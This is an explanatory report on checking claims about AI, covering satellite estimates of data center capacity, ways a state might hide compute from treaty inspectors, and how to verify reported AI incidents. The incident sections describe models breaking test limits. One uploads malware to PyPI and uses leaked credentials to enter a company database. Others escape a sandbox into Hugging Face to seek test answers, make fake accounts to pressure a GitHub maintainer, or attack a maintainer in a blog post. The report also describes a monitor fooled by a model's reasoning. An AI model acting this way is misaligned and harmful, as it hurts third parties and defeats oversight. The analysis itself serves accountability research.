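The larger error at Abilene was in the number of working buildings. Epoch AI had expected the first four to be operating by 1 April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, a record of corrections to its database. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. In an image from 24 March, the third and fourth buildings look complete from outside but have fewer cars beside them than the first two. Epoch AI moved the date for all four to late May. Until then, it had counted twice the site's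 actual working capacity, even though its power estimate per building was sound.

### Misread and missing cooling equipment

At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's cooling-tower model estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts later learned that the equipment they had entered as cooling towers was actually air-cooled condensers. Condensers also have large fans on top, but they pass heat to the air without evaporating water, so each fan removes much less heat, and the model had greatly overestimated the building's power.

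Epoch AI noticed this mistake because the estimate was absurd. If the same confusion had turned 60 MW into 120 MW, the estimate would have looked normal. An investigator can guard against this by checking the type of cooling in a permit or drone photograph, and by comparing the estimate with the substation's capacity.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans to count, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon-designed Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, so an analyst has to use other evidence, such as permits or company statements. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less practical as companies fit more power into the same space.

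Epoch AI partly infers Amazon's total chip purchases from the company's data centers, so using those totals to estimate the chips in the same data centers could be circular. To avoid this, Epoch AI uses only the purchase data that doesn't depend on its data center estimates.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it would be hard to work out from the images how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power it uses. In its study, the Federation responds that images can't show indoor hardware but can independently verify construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity.

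Heim and Pilz are still right about the type of chip, and the number of chips can be calculated from the power only if the type is known. They are also right about consumption, because cooling equipment shows how much heat a site could remove, not how much it removes on a given day. But the results at Omaha, Abilene and Colossus 2 suggest that outsiders can estimate a large site's power capacity well enough to be useful, especially when they can check the images against documents.

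Analysts can also be wrong about whether a building is for AI at all. In April 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Meta's Prometheus project from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. An industry expert familiar with the project had said that one of the tent-like buildings was not for AI, and that Meta had not installed the 129,000 H100 chips that Epoch AI had assumed were in five older data centers there. Sharper images of the roofs would not have shown this.

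Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that a large power load doesn't by itself identify an AI site, because cryptocurrency mines look similar. SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, and said it revealed activity inside in near real time. Such an image can show which cooling systems and substations are warm, but it can't distinguish bitcoin mining from training a language model, because both give off the same amount of heat per megawatt.

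### Who uses the chips, and for what

Colossus 1 changed users in 2026 with almost no visible sign. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic signed an agreement with SpaceX in May to use all of the site's computing capacity. The 15 June entry in Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* reports no major changes since February, apart from some new solar panels next to the facility. An investigator who relied on images would still have attributed the computing to xAI.

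Companies often keep these rental agreements secret, and several may share a site. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. The cooling equipment doesn't show how many of the chips each company uses. It also doesn't show whether a company is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, since both can keep the chips busy.

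The estimates can still set an upper limit on a training run. If every chip in the example's 100 MW building ran continuously at its theoretical peak for 90 days, the building could perform at most about 1.9 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations. Real training runs achieve much less. A developer's claim to have used 10²⁸ operations on a model there in that time would be false even if the power estimate were too low by a factor of 1.4. The building would be large enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but an investigator would need the developer's records or someone who worked on the run to establish that it took place. The limit applies only to a run at a single site, and Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centers.

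## Could a hidden data center be found, and could this support an international agreement?

An analyst checking Abilene or Colossus 2 starts with an address and a claim about it. If two countries agreed to limit AI development, each would also want to know whether the other had large undeclared data centers, and would have to search for them without an address. A single dated photograph can refute a claim about a known building, but even a large collection of photographs of known buildings can't rule out another one elsewhere.

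### How data centers come to light

Epoch AI finds most data centers because somebody has already mentioned them in company announcements, news stories, social media posts or other firms' databases. Its researchers then use satellite images and permits to find the exact location. Even the sites it found by chance, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio, were close to a place it was already studying.

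Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, has compiled a list of more than 500 planned data centers in the United States. According to its *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, many such projects start out under the names of holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Researchers can still trace the permits for these projects, but a government hiding a site from another government could skip public permits and keep reporters away.

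These methods therefore work best on sites whose owners aren't hiding them, or want to hide them only temporarily. Their success in Mississippi or Ohio is weak evidence of how well they would work against a state determined to hide a data center.

### The share that Epoch AI hasn't listed

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI gets this figure by comparing the capacity of the sites it lists with the total in its data on chip sales.

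Much of the other 54% is probably in ordinary cloud data centers that Epoch AI hasn't studied yet, so it shouldn't be read as hidden capacity. The database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and its researchers generally work on the largest sites first. They say that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten gave the database's coverage as 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 15% and 46% figures aren't directly comparable, because a new chip adds more capacity than an old one, but the difference probably also reflects sites that Epoch AI has added since.

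The 54% isn't an upper limit on hidden capacity either, because any chips a country made or bought that never appeared in the sales data would be missing from both the total and the list.

### How small a site can software recognise?

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They attribute the difference to cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary at smaller sites.

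| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, and this facility would fit in about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

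Four misses are too few to establish a detection rate for small sites. A program that detected half of such sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. Analysts would also have to rule out false alarms before they could be confident that they had found a hidden data center. If a country had a million sizeable buildings and a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be a thousand false alarms.

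A bigger problem is that finding ordinary data centers doesn't show whether a program would find a disguised one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They think facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if the owner is actively hiding the site. They rate how well each method works at each size but don't estimate a probability of detection. Measuring that probability would require someone to disguise a real data center and ask a team to find it.

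### Underground, underwater or inside something else

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to evade each detection method it proposes. A state could build underground, pump the waste heat into a large body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant, where its electricity use would attract less attention. The paper also describes infrared imaging as particularly promising because the heat from computing is hard to mask. However, enough moving water can dilute that heat until a satellite can't detect it.

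Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, work out how much water that takes. They consider 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed pods on the seabed, using 150 to 200 MW. The warming at the surface is roughly:

temperature rise = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

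For 200 MW from a cluster 100 metres wide, mixing into 10 metres of seawater with a current of 0.17 metres per second, this gives:

200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) = about 0.3 °C

Natural variation in sea temperature is at least that large, and most open coasts have faster currents. A calm lake would be a much worse hiding place. If its water moved at 0.005 metres per second, even 150 MW of heat from a cluster 300 metres wide would warm the water by about 0.7 °C when mixed through a depth of 35 metres, and by 2.4 °C when confined to the top 10 metres.

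Listening for the site isn't much easier. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it. That usually means entering the country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies.

Construction and repairs are harder to conceal. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site needs. Trackers can follow these ships by their radio signals or by radar satellite. The hardware would also need frequent attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would have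 one about every half hour. A state could install many spares, but Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be an easier choice. Lorries could deliver the equipment, and technicians could walk in to fix it.

A known data center may be an even better place to hide chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers the possibility that a state keeps chips in a secret room at a declared site, or moves them during an inspection. Satellite images would be of little use, because the known data center already accounts for the site's power lines, cooling and staff.

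### Splitting it up

A state could also spread the chips over many small sites and train one model across all of them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers. Each would have 5,000 chips and need about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, making it too small for Clymer's program to detect reliably. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but they think a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford, say, 30% more.

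This example leaves out a risk of dispersal for the concealer, which is that every extra site is another chance to get caught. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, searchers would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of finding at least one. With a 1% chance per site, that would fall to 18%. The chances wouldn't really be independent, since one good disguise could protect all 20 sites. But finding one site could also lead investigators to the rest through a shared builder or supplier.

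### Following the chips and the people

A disguised data center still needs chips, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the company, and the last 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which would put a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is about ten times the size of the underwater cluster, so it isn't very reassuring. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is.

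Governments could do better because they can demand customer records. In *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China jointly control AI chips. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips, enough for three such clusters. The 98.5% is an informed guess about an agreement that doesn't exist, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team is still substantially uncertain about covert projects.

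Someone involved in a secret project might also reveal it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors named in the papers on several models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Builders, electricians and suppliers would add to those numbers. People running a secret project would try to manage with a smaller group, which should become easier as AI agents do more of the work.

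### Restricted chips in China

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, which already provides a test of how well outsiders can track chips. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* uses indictments and investigative reporting to estimate how much computing power has reached China illegally. It makes one estimate from evidence of chips being diverted from the lawful supply chain, and another from evidence of how many brokers in China resell them and in what quantities. A smuggled chip normally has to be both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree. They aren't completely independent, because some sources describe the same chips at both stages.

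Investigators can also compare the number of chips a company has imported with the number in its data centers. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia. The company's chief executive is under scrutiny over close ties to China. A gap like this justifies an inquiry, but it doesn't show where the chips went. They could be in a warehouse or another country, or the count could be incomplete. Nvidia has said that it investigated and found no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted chips.

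Public procurement records have a similar weakness. A Chinese university's tender for a restricted chip would show that the university wanted one, but not that the chip arrived or that it left the United States after the restrictions began. A company registry can link the supplier to a foreign owner, but somebody still has to see the chip or its serial number.

American officials have secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips, according to a report summarised in OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The report is based on two people with direct knowledge. A tracker can show where a shipment went, which an import record can't, but this method isn't open to the public.

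### What the treaty proposals use open sources for

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement focus on hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. But the main proposals don't depend on outsiders finding the hardware from the air or space.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for data centers. They say that fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, whereas a search would find hundreds of data centers without AI chips, including some that run secret government networks. They still think an agreement would benefit from also monitoring construction.

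Wasil and colleagues give satellites a larger role. Remote sensing is one of their ten verification methods, and one of the five that a country can use without the other side's permission. The other four are whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The remaining five methods require inspections or special features in the chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

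- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like the chips' power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Satellite images and open-source information are among 15 supplementary methods, separate from the six, that the team considers too limited or too easy to evade. The team still considers them useful for choosing which suspicious sites to inspect, and points out that evading a satellite can expose a state in other ways. For example, a state that builds underwater may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of it, and someone there could report the project.

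In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly think that one country alone can learn only the broad outline of another's activities, such as its investment in computing and power. They judge that compliance with rules about the computations inside data centers couldn't be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort if the inspected country cooperates.

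The proposals agree closely about the limits of satellites, but this is weaker corroboration because some of the same people contributed to them. Miles Brundage worked on the Oxford report and the six-layer proposal, and Aaron Scher worked on the Oxford report and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The agreement is still persuasive because the reasons behind it hold up regardless of who gave them.

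How much open sources could help also depends on the limit a treaty sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in several proposed agreements. Two would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 5,000 or 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. Satellites have a reasonable chance of finding an undisguised site at the higher limit, but a poor chance at the lower. Another proposal would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. At Scher and Thiergart's ratio of power to chips, 16 H100s need about 20 kilowatts, so searching for them from above would be hopeless.

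### How nuclear inspectors use public information

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has combined public information with inspections for years. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three kinds of information: what states declare, what the agency's inspectors find, and everything else, including open sources. The agency compares the three and reviews each country roughly once a year.

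A database called the Open Source Information System collects much of the public material. It searches news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media for nuclear keywords, and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency also routinely uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections.

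Nuclear inspectors can compare images with a country's declarations and ask for an explanation or a visit if they find an undeclared building. No international body has a similar list of AI chips or the right to go and count them. Inspectors can also measure radioactivity, but chips leave no comparable trace. Wasil and colleagues cite the discovery of new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site as an example of what non-government analysts can do with commercial images, but the site was already well known.

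Krawec recommends a public version of the database for AI, which could include model releases, company disclosures, patents and hardware shipping records. She rates this as highly feasible because researchers could build it without asking any government or developer. She rates a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data center as low in feasibility because some authority would need the power to demand it. The inventory would make the database much more useful for finding hidden sites, because analysts could look for buildings and purchases that the inventory didn't list. Inspectors with a right of entry could then go inside to settle false alarms, which public analysts have also raised in nuclear arms control.

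## How can a single reported AI incident be verified?

Unlike a data center, which stays in place while investigators study it, an AI incident may be over in minutes, and most of its traces are on private computers. On 18 July 2026, during a hacking test that should have had no internet access, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of add-on code for the Python programming language. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 30 July without naming the package. By early September a volunteer had identified the package, and a journalist then checked the match against public records.

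### Five claims in one report

The report that Claude published malware and broke into a company contains at least five claims:

- someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI
- an AI system did it without a person directing each step
- the system was Claude Mythos 5
- its instructions described the exercise as a simulation
- the package harmed a real company

Evidence for one part of a reported incident often doesn't support the other parts. PyPI's records can prove that a malicious package existed, but not that an AI agent uploaded it, since a person could have done so. The agent's instructions need separate evidence because they affect who is to blame. A coding agent that deletes a database may have ignored an order to change nothing, or followed a badly worded request to clear out old tables, and the list of commands it ran could look the same in both cases.

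### From screenshots to server logs

Suppose a customer says a coding agent deleted a company's database. Each kind of evidence in this table can usually settle more of the claim than the one above it.

| Evidence | Who could alter or select it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Anyone with a browser | That there is something to look into | Nearly everything |
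| Share link on the developer's website | The user chooses what to share | The wording of the visible conversation | Hidden instructions, discarded attempts, effects outside the chat |
| Public software records | The site that keeps them | What someone uploaded or changed, and when | Who or what controlled the account |
| Victim's logs | The victim | The damage and how it happened | Whether a person or an AI sent the commands |
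| Developer's logs | The developer | The model, its instructions and every command | Whether the developer has found and disclosed everything |

The evidence in the last two rows comes from parties with a stake in the answer. Public software records can therefore be better evidence for a disputed date than a victim's logs, even though they cover less of the incident.

A share link opens a page on the developer's website that displays a saved conversation. The person who shares it can't type the model's replies, which rules out the simplest forgery. The user could still have asked the model to repeat a threatening sentence or to play a villain. That request would normally appear earlier on the page, but other influences might not. For example, ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to all their conversations, and shared pages have not shown them. A user could set up the role-play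 there and then open the conversation with an innocent question. Memories from earlier chats can also shape a reply without appearing on the page.

Users can also ask for a new answer as often as they like and share only the worst. If a model gives an alarming reply once in 50 attempts, someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The shared conversation would be genuine but very weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

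An investigator can ask the user for a full export of the account's data and send the same messages to the model from a new account. If the new account gets similar replies, hidden instructions probably weren't needed to produce them. Failing to reproduce a reply is weaker evidence, because answers vary and the developer may have changed the model since. The conversation also doesn't prove that the model did what it said. If the model says it deleted a database, somebody still has to check whether the database is gone.

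The company's server logs could establish that, along with the time of the deletion and the account used. If an agent and an employee shared that account, the investigator would also need the agent's session log, which the user or the developer holds.

### The search for an unnamed package

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) withheld the package's name, the upload date and the victims' names, but it included many details an investigator could use. The model found a fictional company's setup instructions, which told new staff to install a package that didn't exist, and uploaded malware under that package's name. The package was available for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The malware sent a security company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up. PyPI's own security systems then removed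 the package.

The earliest of the three incidents in the post dated to April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July. People create about 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day (PyPI, 2026), or 80,000 to 91,000 from the start of April to the day of the review. Public malware databases make the search manageable because they list the packages that security researchers have flagged.

It is easy to identify the wrong package. The security company Corgea suggested one called anthropickit, which someone had uploaded on 14 June, and said that another firm, Aikido, had independently picked it. The package stole passwords and keys when a user installed it, and it had Anthropic's name in it. But a lot of malware steals credentials, and a fictional company's setup instructions had no obvious reason to mention Anthropic. Both firms had started from the same disclosure, so their agreement added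 little evidence.

Corgea called the match plausible but unconfirmed. Later in the same article, it noted that anthropickit needed another piece of software but didn't install it, so anthropickit could fail on a clean computer. Corgea dismissed this problem because Anthropic had reported that the package in its incident ran on 15 systems, but this assumes that anthropickit was that package. The flaw was a small reason to doubt the match.

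The correct answer came from Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord that looks for traces of AI agents on the open web. On 6 September a member called Boyd posted a document that identified the package as mlflow-ui, and said he thought he had written it about a month earlier. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), by a journalist who was following the group, describes two ways to check his suggestion.

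The first, a free database of PyPI downloads, recorded 19 downloads of mlflow-ui on 18 July through pip, Python's standard installer. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 15 systems, because the package had three versions and one system could have downloaded more than one. The second, PyPI's public change log, gave the time of creation and the name of the uploader's account, skydev-mirror-7719. It also showed that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes.

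These checks made Boyd's suggestion more likely but could not prove it. Security companies' scanners install new packages automatically, so other malicious packages that PyPI blocked quickly could have similar download counts. Eighteen minutes is also a poor match for "roughly one hour". Anthropic may have counted up to the package's final deletion, which can come after the quarantine, or it may have been imprecise. As Hakan notes, the method works only if the investigator already has some idea what to look for.

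Boyd said he found the package "with the help of A.I." when asked how he had done it. A log of the search would have been more useful, since it could show how many other packages he considered and why he rejected them. It counts in his favour that he posted three days before Anthropic released the transcript of the incident, so he can't have taken the name from there. If he had obtained a trusted timestamp for the document in early August, nobody would have to rely on his memory for the earlier date.

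### Reading the dates

PyPI's log records the time of creation as 1784374048 seconds after the start of 1970, which is 11:27:28 UTC on 18 July 2026. Several of the other times come from OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), a record in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malware.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27:28 | Someone creates mlflow-ui on PyPI |
| 18 July, 11:43:51 | Stated publication time of the malware record |
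| 18 July, about 11:45 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 18 July, 12:22:37 | The database imports the first researcher's report |
| 28 July | The database imports two reports from an Amazon scanner |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the incident |
| 6 September | Boyd posts his identification |
| 9 September | Anthropic releases the transcript, and the database imports a revised report |

The record was public well before Anthropic's disclosure, so nobody could have created it to fit the story. The current version includes a sentence saying that Anthropic's AI agent made the package, but this was almost certainly added later, because the database imported this version only on 9 September. The report containing the sentence still has a modification time from the morning of 18 July, which could mislead a careless reader into thinking a researcher knew this then. The sentence probably repeats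 what Anthropic had said and shouldn't count as a second source.

The times are also evidence about who stopped the package. Anthropic credited PyPI's security systems. The Austrian newspaper Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credited a man in Vienna who spotted the malware and warned people. They could both be right, because PyPI works with outside researchers who have priority channels for reporting malware. The record's stated publication time is a minute or two before the quarantine, which is consistent with an outside report prompting the quarantine but doesn't prove it.

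Secondary databases can omit the original date of an incident. AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* lists the incident under 30 July, the day of the disclosure, so a search of PyPI's log for that date would be twelve days too late.

### What only Anthropic could supply

Public records showed that the package was uploaded, what it contained and how long PyPI took to block it. They didn't show that an AI system was responsible, and the link to Claude Mythos 5 came from Anthropic. PyPI may hold non-public details, such as the email address behind the account, but those wouldn't necessarily distinguish a person from a model either.

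Anthropic had little reason to invent a break-in by its own model, so its admission is good evidence that the model did it. The same reasoning doesn't support the parts of a disclosure that make the company look better. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told there was no internet access and believed the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that account of Claude's beliefs, saying it should not have made such strong claims from the model's statements alone.

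The log was genuine both times, but Anthropic had changed its interpretation of it. Its researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of real systems. During the incident, the model clearly concluded that the systems were real after about 1% of its actions. It reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation.

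The researchers also edited the transcript shortly before the model committed to its plan, then let it continue. When they added more signs that the system was real, the model was much more likely to acknowledge that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. The model was in fact given an instruction about a simulation, but that instruction doesn't fully explain what it did.

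Outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of the transcript because the company published it. The transcript runs to 1,022 pages, according to Hakan. They can also compare Anthropic's account with public records. Anthropic says in its September assessment that the model published three versions of the package, and OSV lists 2.7.1, 2.7.2 and 2.7.3. The OSV record also includes hashes of two of the package's files. If the transcript contains the complete text of either file, a reader could hash that text and compare the result with the record. A match would be very strong evidence linking the transcript to the package. A mismatch would prove little, because Anthropic had said it would lightly redact the transcript. Repeating the experiments is harder because the model in the test ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

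Harm was the hardest part to check from outside. Anthropic said it believed that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which had deliberately installed the package in isolated environments to examine it. It said this only after the July disclosure, which could easily give the impression of 15 victims. One vendor's scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. No public record shows this break-in, and although the vendor's logs might, Anthropic hasn't named the company.

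The description of the victim fitted many firms, and Sharma (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Incident* that several people had asked whether it was his company, StepSecurity. StepSecurity had received no warning, but that wasn't conclusive, because Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations affected by its incidents. StepSecurity asked Anthropic, the only party that could rule it out so quickly, and Anthropic confirmed in writing that StepSecurity wasn't one of the three.

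Estimates of what might have happened need to be assessed separately from evidence of what did happen. The genuine package that mlflow-ui imitated was downloaded 778,243 times on 18 July. Hakan suggests that if 1% of those downloads had been of the fake, it would have stolen about 7,800 credentials within a day. The 1% is only illustrative. Users would have had to request mlflow-ui by name, and it was downloaded only 19 times. Heute's headline says that the man in Vienna prevented a "digital inferno", which goes well beyond the records.

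### Has the developer found everything?

A developer can publish an accurate transcript of one incident and still miss others. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs with an AI agent and reported three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, its staff found another set of tests that had internet access. During one of these tests, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused a fourth incident.

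Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or roughly 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, though four incidents are a small test of the search. Anthropic also found that one type of AI monitor would have missed the mlflow-ui incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Claude might make the same mistake when reviewing transcripts.

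METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is the outside reviewer. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. The agreement Anthropic announced in September covers all four incidents, includes transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and permits Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two organisations can extend it.

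This access would allow METR to check claims that outsiders can't, such as whether the published transcript matches the original and whether Anthropic has overlooked related incidents. Questioning employees is particularly useful, because METR can't learn from a log why nobody noticed the open internet connection. But the announcement only describes what METR may examine, so it is not evidence that METR agrees with Anthropic's conclusions.

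### When the victim has its own account

An intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's working systems. Hugging Face also published an account, so outsiders could compare it with OpenAI's.

The two companies held different records. Hugging Face could examine what an intruder did on its servers and which data the intruder reached. OpenAI had the models' instructions, their reasoning and the commands they sent. If a command in OpenAI's transcript matches an entry in Hugging Face's logs to the second, the match is much stronger evidence than either company's word. The match is weaker evidence if one company wrote its account after reading the other's, and companies dealing with a break-in have good reasons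 to share information before they publish. An investigator should therefore check when each company first recorded a detail, as well as whether their final reports agree.

There is no comparable account of the mlflow-ui incident from the company whose database Claude entered. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by its incidents, and neither had noticed the activity before Anthropic told them. A victim that learns of an attack from the developer can still search its old logs for signs of the attack, if it has kept them.

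Secondary accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion differ in small ways. Willison (2026) refers to one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's July post refers to several. Willison also says the model was looking for the answers to the test it was taking. Hugging Face's logs might show that an intruder opened a file of answers, but only OpenAI's transcripts could show why. Anthropic's post also needed a correction because it gave the wrong name for the test. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own reports are better sources for the number of models involved and their aims.

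### A public trail on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on 4 August. During its tests of Claude Mythos 5 in July, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, the model then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

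Much of this happened in public on GitHub, where a proposed change normally has its own page showing the code, the author's account name, and the comments with their times. Readers can see whether the maintainer accepted the code, and the maintainer can confirm what happened without help from the institute or Anthropic. Investigators should save such pages early, because GitHub can suspend accounts and users can delete comments. People who follow a project may also have copies of the discussion in their email notifications.

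Someone who read only the comments could have mistaken the fake accounts for several people who agreed with each other. The transcripts are needed to show that one model controlled them all. The institute had run the tests itself, so both it and Anthropic had access to records of what the model did. Both published further analyses on 23 October. Their agreement about the basic events is useful, but it is weaker evidence than if they had studied different runs.

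The instructions differed from those in the mlflow-ui test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute deliberately gave the model internet access. According to Anthropic, the institute's instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made the task very difficult or impossible within the rules. An article that merged the two incidents into one story about a misconfigured test would misreport both the internet access and the mistake.

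What a count refers to can change as people repeat it. Constantin reports Anthropic's statement that the model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. The introduction to the same article says that the model "went outside the test" in nine of 43. These claims may differ, since a model could leave the test without affecting anyone. Some of the nine runs may also not have involved GitHub. The institute ran the tests, so its own report is the right place to check what the nine have in common.

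The institute said the incident caused no real-world harm. If harm means that somebody ran the malicious code, investigators can partly verify that claim by checking whether the project accepted the code. The maintainer still had to deal with an attack and a group of fake supporters, and might reasonably count that as harm. Either way, the event qualifies as an AI incident because the model broke the limits of the test.

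### Malware without an attacker

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock sent written instructions to an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and ran the scripts the model wrote in reply. ESET had found copies on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to see whether antivirus programs recognise them.

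The program turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET's technical analysis was largely right. The file existed, it used an AI model, and it could produce harmful code. ESET had also said that the program looked like a proof of concept and that its researchers hadn't seen it in a real attack. But many readers took "first AI-powered ransomware" to mean that criminals had begun using it.

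An upload to VirusTotal shows only that somebody had a copy of the file. The uploader could be a victim, a criminal checking whether antivirus programs would catch it, or the researcher who wrote it. Studying the code more closely might not have revealed which, because a realistic prototype is supposed to resemble malware used in attacks. Reports from victims would have been better evidence of an attack, but there weren't any. The researchers could settle the question because they had the source code and a paper describing the project.

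### An agent with an unknown owner

The reverse problem arose in February 2026, when the target and the harm were obvious but nobody knew who was behind the agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an account that presented itself as an AI agent. A post on the agent's blog then attacked him personally and accused him of prejudice against AI. The rejected contribution, Shambaugh's explanation and the blog post were all public, so there was little doubt about the order of events.

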